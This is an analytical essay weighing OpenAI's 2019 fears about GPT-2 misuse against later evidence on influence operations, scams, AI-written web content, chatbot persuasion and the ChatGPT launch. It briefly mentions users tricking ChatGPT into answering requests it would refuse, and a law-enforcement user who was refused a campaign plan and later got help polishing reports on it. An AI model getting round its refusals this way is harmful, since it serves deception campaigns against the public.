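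A campaign can publish posts and still fail completely. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese campaign that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI gave the campaign the lowest rating, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*.

### The campaigns of October 2026

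The strongest evidence for the 2019 fear of propaganda came on 8 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two more campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention.

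The operators of the Russian campaign appear to have controlled a research centre in Latin America whose local employees did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), they released a recording during protests in Bolivia in May in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied it. In another fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

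OpenAI rated the Iranian campaign 4 and the Russian one 5, and Johnson said they were the first high-impact campaigns it had reported. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had warned that synthetic text, audio, images and video might combine in ways nobody had anticipated. The fake recordings fit that warning better than any of the four misuses it had listed.

But the operations relied on AI less than the ratings might suggest. The Russian centre's employees seem to have produced most of its original research themselves. The operators also used ChatGPT for office work, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that they used it to update their bosses. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

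That effect is smaller than OpenAI once expected. Its earlier forecast, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT*, was that language models "will likely transform online influence operations". So far they have mostly saved the operators time. One campaign with a rating of 5 isn't a trend, but it does show that Clark was right to add "so far" in 2024.

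### Impersonation and fraud

Fraud has more obvious victims. OpenAI's 2026 threat report describes scammers, very probably in Cambodia, who offered to recover money that people had lost to other scammers. They invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and ran a copy of the FBI's website for reporting internet crime. They used ChatGPT to help make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Their messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. The FBI warned the public about the scam and said it particularly targeted elderly people.

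OpenAI had no experiment to support its 2019 prediction of impersonation, as Clark later pointed out. These scammers mostly asked for translation, sometimes into "American English" or the manner of a lawyer. Fluent English was more useful to them than imitating a particular person's style.

A second group in Cambodia bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service greeted those who clicked. Staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks". Judging by the group's own records, it was dealing with hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI thought the advertisements were a major reason the men responded.

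This comes close to the mass-produced deception OpenAI feared in 2019, and it seems to have done more measurable damage than most of the propaganda. But we can't say how much of the loss AI caused, because romance scams are much older than language models, and without AI the scammers might have hired translators. Cases are also hard to count, because a request to translate a message or build a website often looks innocent. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that a meaningful share of the suspicious activity it saw was ambiguous in this way.

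### Operations that OpenAI could not see

In October 2025 a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI learned of the operation because the user wanted help editing such reports, which described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran on their own machines.

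OpenAI's earlier forecast was right that propagandists would turn to models with public weights if companies restricted access to the best ones. So we can infer rather little about what governments are doing from a lack of evidence in OpenAI's records, and in 2026 those governments can download far better models than GPT-2.

The campaign against Takaichi doesn't seem to have achieved much. The most popular of its YouTube videos had been viewed four times by late November, although the user claimed that social media companies had removed nearly 200 of its accounts in the first few days. In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, OpenAI argued that low engagement was "not the point". This is more convincing for the attacks on individuals. The same user described posting a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living Chinese dissident. A campaign like that can frighten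 its target without changing anyone else's mind. (It dates from 2023, and OpenAI did not establish that AI had produced the images.)

### How much text do machines now write?

The low-grade content that Clark worried about is easier to measure than covert propaganda, though software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages dating from 2019 to 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The study used two detectors and corrected for their error rates, estimated from text of known origin and from pages older than 2022. It found that about 24% of pages had AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

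The estimated share of machine-written text was close to zero before 2022, when GPT-2 had already been freely available for more than two years. But Visokay and colleagues assumed that such text was rare in those years so that they could count most of the detectors' hits as false alarms. Their early figures are therefore not independent evidence that nobody flooded the web with GPT-2 text. The later growth is much too large for this assumption to explain.

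AI text is less common on the most prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many other well-connected sites linked to them and estimated a share of 11.6% in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the bottom group. The two least-connected groups accounted for about four-fifths of the growth, but they also hold about 70% of the pages.

Other estimates vary widely depending on where the text was published. An audit cited by Visokay and colleagues found signs of AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local papers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates of roughly 40% for articles on the publishing sites Medium and Quora and over 5% for new articles in the English Wikipedia. It also notes that few researchers have measured AI text on social media, where OpenAI expected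 much of the faked content to appear.

These figures bear out OpenAI's 2019 forecast that language models would make text much cheaper to produce. They are weak evidence about misuse, because a hairdresser who asks a chatbot to tidy up a web page counts the same as someone who fabricates news. OpenAI had noticed this difficulty by 2022, when it wrote that fully automated copywriting could benefit the people producing it and still make information worse for everyone. A search for malicious users would miss that harm, because it can occur without anyone intending it.

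### Can machine-written text change minds?

In 2019 OpenAI's partners tested whether readers found GPT-2's stories credible, not whether the stories changed anyone's opinion. Researchers have since run large randomised experiments on persuasion with newer models and found substantial effects.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real political advertising. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video supporting the same policy, or an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment with an older model in a similar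 setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the advertisers. A typical conversation had seven turns, and the chatbot wrote about 600 words, so participants spent longer on its arguments than on the video. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards.

In a study of the 2024 US presidential race, six minutes with a chatbot moved supporters of the other candidate by up to about four points on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Some of this effect seems to last, with roughly one-third remaining after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reported that opposition voters often moved by 10 points or more in experiments across four countries.

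In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think. They asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI model about one of eight real petitions, or about something non-political. Those who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

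All this supports the 2019 fear in one important respect, which is that language models can now write persuasive political arguments. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots never refused to make them. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to listen, and doubted whether anyone could easily get so many people to listen outside a paid survey. They suggested that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle to persuasion by AI. The six Russian tweets and the romance scammers who had to buy advertisements also suggest that attention is hard to get.

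Someone who controlled a popular chatbot would not face that obstacle, because its users would already be asking it for information. Chen and colleagues worry that as people come to rely on AI for political information and advice on elections, whoever gains control of such a system could persuade them on a large scale. OpenAI's 2019 list did not include this risk. It described people using a model to write to strangers, and GPT-2 had no audience of its own.

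## What did OpenAI expect of ChatGPT, and what happened?

In November 2022, few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract a large audience. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who spoke after the launch, when they already knew how popular it had become. OpenAI's launch post gave no forecast. On launch day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" on Twitter. He also wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", in a thread that Willison (2025) looked back on.

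### A chatbot shelved and revived

OpenAI started building the chatbot in early 2022 as a way to improve its language models. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that one team wanted to train the models on human feedback, which conversation produces constantly. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, the team borrowed the idea of a conversational interface from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that searched the internet and wrote answers.

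OpenAI showed a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference in 2022, but hardly anyone noticed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that test users didn't take to ChatGPT as the company had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked the right data to train them. Forbes reported in February 2023, in a passage Willison quotes, that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 to focus on the specialised ones. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman said.

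In mid-November the executives changed their minds, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in Picciano (2023), *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* An executive told staff that they would release "Chat with GPT-3.5" to the public for free in two weeks. This confused some of them, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model that was nearly ready and due in early 2023. They launched the chatbot 13 days later as ChatGPT.

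Accounts differ on why OpenAI released ChatGPT before GPT-4. Roose's sources said that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and thought an old model could gather useful feedback for the new one. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's November 2023 report for The Atlantic, attributed that fear to rumours about Anthropic. Forbes reported that the specialised chatbots had failed to catch on inside OpenAI, and that image generators such as Stable Diffusion had increased interest in AI. The Verge reported that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished, and that John Schulman, a co-founder, cast the deciding vote. He and Altman thought it important to make AI available to people quickly. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, but it told Kahn that this was a coincidence.

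OpenAI's low expectations are hard to reconcile with its fear of rivals. Executives who rushed to beat a competitor's chatbot must have thought somebody would care who came first, though perhaps they had investors and other AI researchers in mind and not the general public. According to Hao and Warzel, leaders told staff to treat the release as a "low-key research preview" and not as a product launch, but that wording may have been partly tactical.

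### What the staff predicted

The best-known evidence of low expectations is the betting pool in which the highest guess was 100,000 users. Willison quoted the account from Hao and Warzel, who got it from one employee.

The Verge published a slightly different account in December 2024, after interviewing four people who worked on ChatGPT. It described a poll on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The two accounts may describe separate polls, or one poll that people remembered differently. If The Verge is right, at least one person guessed the right scale, so not every guess was too low by a factor of ten. The typical guess was still too low by a factor of at least 20.

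The table shows what people said about their expectations and when they said it.

| When they spoke | Who | What they said they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day | Altman | An "early demo"; language interfaces would be a big deal |
| January 2023 | Altman | About a tenth of the response |
| January 2023 | Brockman | Didn't know whether it would work |
| March 2023 | Schulman | A following, but not mainstream popularity |
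| November 2023 | An unnamed employee | At most 100,000 users in the first week |
| November 2023 | Brockman | The real excitement would come with GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | Staff interviewed by The Verge | Mostly 10,000 to 50,000 users |

Only the first row dates from before anyone knew the outcome, and it contains no number. The later recollections roughly agree. A tenth of the actual first-week response would have been a little over 100,000 users, so Altman seems to have expected about as many as the highest guess in the betting pool.

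A remark Brockman made about GPT-4 on ChatGPT's first anniversary, which Teo reported in *ChatGPT just turned one*, makes the mistake look narrower. OpenAI's staff did expect the public to get excited about a language model, but a few months later and about a better one, GPT-4. That model came out in March 2023, so their timing was off by less than four months.

There were some reasons to be pessimistic about chatbots. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped earlier that year, and in mid-November Meta released Galactica, a model meant to help scientists, then withdrew it after three days because it made up research. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history in MIT Technology Review, is the fullest record of what the builders remembered three months after the release. In it, Liam Fedus, a scientist on the ChatGPT team, said he knew the odds were against the chatbot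 because so many general-purpose ones had failed. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said staff were surprised because they had worked with the models so much that they forgot how the models would strike outsiders.

OpenAI's actions before the launch are better evidence of its expectations than people's later memories. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would never have launched just before the winter holidays if he had known how big it would be. He had planned to release it, go home, and look at the results afterwards. OpenAI had also set aside far too little computing capacity, which suggests that it didn't expect a hit.

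### What the trial users could show

Before releasing the chatbot, OpenAI's team tested a prototype on about 50 friends and relatives, and Turley emailed each of them every day. Fedus recalled that about 10% used it daily. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Brockman remembered the testers as lukewarm. Schulman told Heaven that they had liked it, and Fedus said the trial had convinced the team that people might really enjoy it. All three could be describing the same results. Five daily users out of 50 could look like failure to someone hoping for general enthusiasm, but two of those five could hardly stop using it, which was a promising sign. The team did not see these figures as evidence that the product would last until later.

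OpenAI could learn something from a trial like this about whether people who had tried the chatbot would keep using it, but not about how many strangers would try it, because every tester had been personally invited. Schulman recalled that his Twitter feed filled with screenshots of conversations in the days after the launch. Fifty people testing an unreleased prototype could not have produced sharing on that scale.

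### "A completely new risk"

Programmers had been able to use GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, through OpenAI's API for most of the year. Agarwal said the team therefore "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", and in her view GPT-3.5 was already safe enough. ChatGPT's extra training had also taught it to refuse many harmful requests. According to Heaven, the team applied the standard it had set for earlier models and made no special preparations.

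OpenAI did some extra testing before releasing ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said that everybody at OpenAI tried to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. Outside groups did the same, and trusted users got early access. Agarwal said this turned up unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. Schulman's main worry was that the model made things up. It seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than other models on what he called limited evaluations, and the team decided to release it.

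The testers had little time. Most of the system existed by mid-November, but Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, told The Verge that nobody had yet tested it for security weaknesses. The staff cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the last two weeks before the launch on red-teaming. Leike's "everybody" is also hard to reconcile with Hao and Warzel's report that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. Staff may have tested the model without knowing the date, or Leike may have been speaking loosely.

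As far as it goes, the comparison with GPT-3.5 is reasonable. If a new model is a little safer than one that people can already use, then swapping one for the other should reduce harm. But ChatGPT didn't replace GPT-3.5 for the same group of programmers. It brought in millions of people who had never used a language model, and the total amount of harm depends on both the model and the number of people using it:

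harmful conversations = rate per conversation × number of conversations

Suppose, with invented rates, that programmers and their customers hold 100,000 conversations a day with the older model and one in 1,000 goes badly. That makes 100 bad conversations a day. If the new model halves the rate but people hold five million conversations a day, the total is 2,500. The model is twice as safe, and there is 25 times as much harm. (There is also far more benefit, which a full accounting would have to include.)

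OpenAI's low forecast of ChatGPT's reach made its safety reasoning look stronger than it was. If only 50,000 people had used it, comparing the two models would have covered most of what mattered. Agarwal made a similar point in March 2023. He said the company had known about the problems users were finding, such as bias and ways to trick the model into answering requests it would normally refuse, but ChatGPT's popularity had made them "bubble up and become critical".

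In OpenAI's defence, Schulman said that a company can't wait until a system is perfect, and Leike thought it very hard to anticipate the real safety problems before people start using the system. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on watching what users did and then reacting. In the launch post, it invited reports of harmful outputs and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for the best feedback. The offer made sense for a preview with a modest following, and the feedback helped OpenAI update ChatGPT several times within three months.

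### What the board knew

OpenAI's board, which ran the non-profit that controlled the company, didn't hear about ChatGPT before its release, according to Helen Toner, a member at the time. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Altman and Brockman were also on the board, so she presumably meant the members who didn't work at OpenAI.

Toner offered this as an example of Altman withholding information, which she said he had done for years. A more innocent explanation is that the executives thought they were putting a new interface on an old model for a few tens of thousands of people, and didn't consider it worth the board's time. Both explanations could be true, and the launch alone isn't enough to tell. But even if the innocent one is right, a board that hears only about releases executives expect to matter will miss the ones whose importance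 they underestimate.

### From one million users to 1.2 billion

Users in Japan crashed ChatGPT's servers within hours of the launch, while the team in San Francisco was asleep. Fedus said the team didn't realise that "this is big" until the next day. The figures below come from OpenAI or its staff unless the table lists another source.

| Date | Users | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 1 million | Total so far |
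| Early February 2023 | Over 30 million | Two unnamed insiders; period unclear |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Weekly, as reported by The Verge |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million | Weekly |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | Weekly |
| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly |

The 2025 figure comes from a speech by Altman, covered in Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), and CTV News reported the February 2026 figure. In the latest count, more than 100 million users were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. These figures can count someone with several accounts or devices more than once. OpenAI acknowledges this in its own research, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* pointed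 out.

OpenAI kept misjudging ChatGPT's growth after the launch, first too low and later too high. It forecast that its revenue would pass $1 billion in 2024, according to documents seen by Kahn in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. By December 2024, The Verge was describing ChatGPT alone as a $4 billion business. OpenAI then hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but reached that number about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). A hope is not quite a forecast, but this error was much smaller than the one staff made in 2022, when they had no data on the product instead of years of it.

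### Where the 100 million figure came from

The often-repeated claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months comes from a study by the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. Hu (2023) reported the study for Reuters on 1 February 2023, in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The study relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic from the outside and put the average at about 13 million visitors a day. The study also estimated 57 million monthly users in the first month, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*.

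Two days after Hu's story, Roose published much lower figures of more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of OpenAI's own data. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison considered these much more reliable than Similarweb's estimates, which are based partly on information from browser extensions.

He was probably right. The daily figures are easier to compare because they cover roughly the same weeks. One person can visit several times a day, so visits should outnumber visitors, but Similarweb counted more than twice as many visitors as the insiders counted visits. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. ChatGPT often turned people away with a notice that it was at capacity, and Similarweb could have counted those people as visitors while OpenAI didn't count them as users. Within a year OpenAI reported 100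 million weekly users, a stricter standard than UBS had used, so the UBS estimate was most likely some months early.

Whether ChatGPT's growth was a record also depends on what it is compared with. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compared several products by months since launch. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion users, compared with 49 for TikTok and 103 for Facebook. But for about the first two and a half years after launch, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age, partly because it had absorbed the users of another app. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its AI assistant after 20 months, because it had built the assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. ChatGPT's growth is more impressive than Meta AI's because it started without an existing user base.

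The forecasts were still too low. Even by the insiders' lower figure, ChatGPT had at least 300 times as many users after two months as the betting pool's highest guess for the first week.

### Computing power, politics and homework

The most immediate problem was a shortage of computing power. "The dashboards at that time were just always red," Kim recalled. Altman wrote that an average conversation cost "single-digit cents". At five cents per conversation and one conversation per visit, the five million daily visits would cost $250,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a week, for a product that earned nothing. OpenAI had expected to bring in less than $30 million in all of 2022. In February 2023 it began selling a $20 monthly subscription.

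When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to two people who told Roose they had seen the exchange. Altman also feared that too much excitement would provoke regulators or make later releases disappointing.

OpenAI also misjudged how people would react to ChatGPT's political views. Schulman told Heaven that he hadn't realised how many users would test them, or how much they would mind about them. He thought OpenAI could have reduced the problem by making better decisions when it collected the training data. Part of the cause was that OpenAI had deliberately given ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion, because some executives, including Altman, had found the heavy restrictions on DALL-E 2, its image generator, paternalistic. In January 2023 the conservative magazine National Review ran an article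 headed "ChatGPT Goes Woke", which complained of left-wing answers about drag queens and the 2020 election. Slightly slanted answers that few people would have minded in a chatbot used by a few thousand enthusiasts became a political matter once millions were using it.

Students were using ChatGPT for homework within a day of its release, as Kahn noted, and many school districts, including New York City's, soon banned it. OpenAI had not mentioned students or schools in its launch post. Its safety review would have struggled to catch this problem anyway, because testers were looking for bad outputs, and a competent essay on *Macbeth* is a good output that becomes a problem when a pupil hands it in.

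Young people turned out to be central to ChatGPT's audience. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that about 10% of the world's adults were using it by July 2025. Users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the 2.6 billion daily messages in the study, which excluded minors. The Harvard economist David Deming, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he had known young people would be heavier users, "but the scale is surprising".

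### How rivals reacted

OpenAI had hurried partly because it feared that a competitor would release a chatbot first, and the launch then made its competitors hurry too. Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its AI products. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes Google's top lawyer summoning four employees on a Friday shortly before Christmas. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Microsoft, which had agreed in January to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. The Chinese company Baidu was preparing one as well.

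Some of this would have happened anyway. Google had the technology, Anthropic was reportedly building a chatbot, and GPT-4 was only months away. So ChatGPT probably affected how soon companies released chatbots, and how ready they were, more than whether companies built them. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them.

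OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3.5 dealt only with what the model would write, so it could not have shown whether a rival would release its own chatbot sooner and with less testing. By March 2023, Agarwal was telling Heaven that the stakes were "a lot higher" than six months before. She said people had treated ChatGPT as a playful chatbot and forgiven its mistakes, but when Google and Microsoft attached the same kind of model to a search engine, a single false answer became a big issue.

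## Were these errors, reasonable bets or public relations?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement of principles, gives the company's explanation for withholding GPT-2, but a person who helped to plan the release says the explanation is wrong. OpenAI says it used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that changed the world. AGI is roughly a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person. On that view, developers can't learn much about the dangerous system from the weaker ones before it, and can only practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI says this was its approach to GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

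Miles Brundage publicly disagreed within days. He wrote that "none" of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on AGI arriving suddenly, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He called this fully consistent with the iterative deployment the company now recommends, and added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

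A 2019 recording supports Brundage's account of what he believed. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell gave an interview to the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, which published it as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage criticised "overly confident views" that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered a great deal, and said the evidence increasingly pointed to a "more sort of gradual world". He said this six years before the dispute, so he can't have made it up to win the argument. Clark similarly remembers that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they also saw all the successors OpenAI could build by making it larger.

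OpenAI's version is still partly right, because its staff did see the release as practice for more dangerous models. But there is good reason to practise even if you expect the danger to grow gradually rather than in sudden jumps.

Brundage's claim that this was already iterative deployment fits the later part of 2019 better than it fits February. Solaiman and colleagues described staged release as a way to leave time between models for studying risks and benefits, which is close to what OpenAI now means by iterative deployment. In February, OpenAI had not promised to release anything more. It also couldn't take back any version of GPT-2 once it had published the weights, whereas it could have switched off ChatGPT at any time.

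The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a similar distinction in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to the 2025 statement. He wrote that a developer that keeps its model closed can release more aggressively because it has much better options if something goes wrong. He also defended the GPT-2 decision, noting that critics had wanted the full model at once, when nobody understood what its effects might be. The effects turned out to be "nothing", he wrote, but releasing in steps is meant to reveal that while the developer can still turn the system off. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight." He is right about hindsight, but OpenAI could not turn off the versions of GPT-2 it had already released, only withhold the rest.

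Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was now putting the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release. The 2025 statement doesn't put it there. It also says that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that OpenAI may one day have to keep some models in restricted settings. His complaint is really about what readers, and OpenAI's own staff, will conclude from an account in which the one famous delay was unnecessary.

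### When does withholding a model pay?

It is possible to ask whether OpenAI was too cautious without settling what its staff thought about AGI. Withholding a model pays if

p × H × r > C

where p is the chance that people will seriously misuse the model, H is the harm if they do, r is the share of that harm that withholding would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay to everyone else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 5%, H is 100 units of harm and C is 1 unit. Releasing the model then does 5 units of harm on average. Withholding it is worthwhile if that prevents 30% of the harm, because 1.5 units is more than C. It is a mistake if that prevents only 10%, because 0.5 units is less than C. The harm prevented equals C when r is 20%.

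The table keeps H and C the same and shows how effective withholding must be for different values of p.

| Chance of serious misuse (p) | Share of harm that withholding must prevent (r) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |

People in 2019 argued a great deal about p, whether GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous, but nobody could measure it. They had much better evidence about r, which depended on how easily others could copy the model. And r alone can be enough to settle the matter, since even someone who fully shared OpenAI's fears should have opposed withholding GPT-2 if they thought bad actors would get an equivalent model almost as soon anyway.

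For governments, r was probably close to zero, because they could easily afford the $50,000 to $100,000 a copy would cost. For less capable abusers, it depended on how soon someone published a copy. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that month the Brown students published their full-size copy. An amateur who wanted something like the full model therefore had to wait about six months.

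How much harm could six months prevent? Suppose that misuse would have been spread evenly over five years. If the delay does nothing except postpone the start, it removes a tenth of the harm, so r is 10% and withholding fails the test. But suppose that people use the six months to build defences, and these reduce the remaining harm by a quarter. Then

r = 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.25) = 0.325

and withholding saves about 1.6 units, more than it costs. The delay has the same length in both cases, and what matters is whether anyone does something useful with it.

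People did some useful work during the delay. OpenAI's partners tested readers and adapted the model to extremist writing, and two teams built detectors. But OpenAI's own detector wasn't accurate enough to work alone, and OpenAI gave the other team so little access that it had to build its own generator first. EFF had predicted this problem in February, when it complained that OpenAI was preventing independent researchers from studying the risks and finding ways to reduce them. It also argued that no delay would make the public safer. That seems too strong, since a delay can help if the right people have access to the model in the meantime. But OpenAI could probably have raised r by sharing the model with more researchers, though this would have increased the risk of leaks.

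### Did withholding GPT-2 make people copy it?

Clark came to believe that the slow release had partly defeated its own purpose. In his 2024 essay he wrote that it "spurred a greater interest" in building and publishing models like GPT-2, because people saw OpenAI break with the field's habits and wanted to correct it. He named Grover, the Brown students' model and Salesforce's CTRL as examples. He suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it outright, because fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

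He is probably right about the number of copies. Two of the three teams he named first wanted to study OpenAI's model but couldn't get adequate access. Connor Leahy, the student in Munich, has said the secrecy gave GPT-2 a mystique and made copying it more appealing. Salesforce is a weaker example, since a software company may have had its own reasons to build a language model.

But the number of copies does not determine r. If OpenAI had published the full model in February, nobody would have needed to copy it, but every spammer would have had it then. Even if withholding GPT-2 provoked the Brown students' copy, it kept a model of that quality off the public internet until August, so the copy only shortened the delay from nine months to six.

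For withholding to have done more harm than good, it must have led people to build something worse than GPT-2. Grover, the model designed to write fake news, is the best candidate. Its makers might never have built it if OpenAI had given them what they wanted. (They also got a good detector out of it, which counts on the other side.)

Clark's other reason for doubt was the falling cost of training. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019, twice a public estimate, and at $500 in 2024, also doubled to be safe. From this 200-fold drop in five years, he concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. This is a good argument against withholding a model for years, but it matters less for a delay of months. If the price fell at a steady rate, it would have dropped from $100,000 to around $45,000 during the nine months of the staged release, which is still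 too much for most amateurs.

### The value of the precedent

So far the calculation has treated GPT-2 as a model that mattered only for itself. OpenAI's staff didn't see it that way. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Brundage said that researchers had kept results back before, but that OpenAI was doing so explicitly because of misuse and was trying to make this a norm among AI laboratories. We can add a term for the value of the precedent:

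(p × H × r) + B > C

If withholding GPT-2 set a valuable enough precedent for other developers, it was worthwhile even if it prevented no misuse. Several companies followed OpenAI's lead that year, which is some evidence that the precedent had value.

B could also be negative. EFF feared that private laboratories, which already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code secret, would use OpenAI's example as an excuse to publish less. And if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, they may ignore the next warning. Mowshowitz wrote that people who conclude that OpenAI "looked silly" in 2019, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake, are in serious trouble. In his view, anyone who refuses to respond "too early" to a technology that improves exponentially will respond too late.

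This is why the 2025 quarrel mattered for future releases as well as for the historical record. A precedent is useful only if later developers think it was sensible, and OpenAI was now telling them that its caution had been out of proportion to the model's apparent power.

Judged only by its effect on misuse, the decision to withhold GPT-2 looks like one that a reasonable person could have made either way in February 2019. Withholding the model became hard to defend after 22 August, when anyone could download a similar one.

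### How much do nine quiet months prove?

The lack of misuse in 2019 is weaker evidence than people on either side tend to assume. Suppose there was a 5% chance that GPT-2 was dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have caused visible harm within nine months 40% of the time. Suppose also that a safe model would have caused none. (These numbers are invented too.) If nine months pass quietly, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

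(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.03 / 0.98 ≈ 3%

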